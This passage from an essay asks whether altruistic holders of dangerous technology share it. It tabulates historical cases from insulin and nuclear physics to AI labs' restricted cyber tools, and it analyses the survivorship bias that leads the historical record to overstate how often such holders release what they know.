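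The restrictions may also be good for business. A company that starts with few users needs fewer computers, gains a reputation for having something powerful, and can offer its best customers a privilege. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits to the organisations taking part, which is a real expense but might also help it win large customers.

An altruist and a profit-seeker might both restrict these models, so decisions in which the two motives conflict reveal more about the holder's motive. For example, a company that gave its cyber tools to small hospitals before large banks would be giving up revenue to protect people who can't easily protect themselves.

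### The cases against the five premises

The table compares the cases with the premises given at the beginning. A dash means the question didn't arise because the holder chose to withhold the technology.

| Case | Altruistic enough? | Judged sharing good? | Could do it alone? | Did others fail to prevent it? | Widely available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin, 1923 | Yes | Yes, with controls | No, needed manufacturers | Yes, after a patent dispute | To about half of those who need it |
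| The Web, 1993 | Yes, at little cost | Yes | Yes | Yes, nobody tried | Mostly |
| Joliot, 1939 | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | The knowledge, but not the technology |
| American physicists, 1940 | Yes | No | – | – | No |
| Rotblat, 1939 | Yes | Yes, with later regret | Yes, by telling colleagues | Yes | No |
| Hall, 1944 | Probably | Yes, for one state | Yes | Yes | No |
| *The Progressive*, 1979 | Probably | Yes | Only the idea | Yes, after six months | No |
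| Meta's Llama | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly, but ageing |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's cyber tools | Unclear | No | – | – | No |

Only the Web clearly meets the first four premises and nearly meets the fifth. It was also cheap to give away, and in 1993 it looked harmless. When sharing was expensive or dangerous, the holder kept some control, told only a few people, or released knowledge that most people had no means to use.

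The first column is the least certain because a holder's motives could be mixed. Lilly could call giving up a patent public spirit, but doing so also protected its place in the market. Joliot believed in open science and also needed funding. The later columns rest on facts outsiders can check, such as who filed a lawsuit or what an insulin pen costs.

### The secrets that nobody discovered

These cases are a sample biased toward release, because a release leaves evidence such as a published paper, a court case or a product, while a successfully kept secret leaves very little. If a holder dies without anyone learning her secret, historians cannot include her case.

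Suppose 100 altruists each discover something dangerous. Ten publish it and 90 keep it secret, and outsiders eventually learn about nine of the 90. A historian would then find ten releases and nine secrets, and might conclude that about half of such altruists publish. The true figure is one in ten. In general, if a share *r* of holders release and outsiders discover a share *s* of the secrets, the share of releases among known cases is

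*r* / [*r* + (1 − *r*) × *s*].

The smaller *s* is, the more generous holders seem.

Some secrets are easier to discover than others. Weart could write about the censorship of 1940 because the war had ended, the participants had kept their letters, and the bomb had made them famous. If uranium had turned out to be useless for weapons, few people would have cared which papers an American committee had delayed. Sometimes outsiders notice the secrecy itself, as when Soviet physicists guessed that the Americans had a programme because well-known names had disappeared from the journals.

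The United States discloses that it has more than 5,000 secrecy orders in force on patent applications, but not what the inventions are. Most of these orders probably have little to do with altruism, but they far outnumber the famous cases of release.

Secret releases can also go unnoticed. Hall's became public half a century later, and only because American codebreakers had read Soviet telegrams. Kroenig's data must omit any transfer that both governments managed to hide. The bias towards release is therefore strongest for open publication, the kind of release that would make a technology widely available.

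Each famous case also leaves out the people who held back. Thousands worked at Los Alamos, and only a handful are known to have passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Hall's case shows that one person in a large group was willing to share secrets. To estimate how likely the next holder is to do the same, we would also need to count the colleagues who had the same knowledge and fears but told no one.
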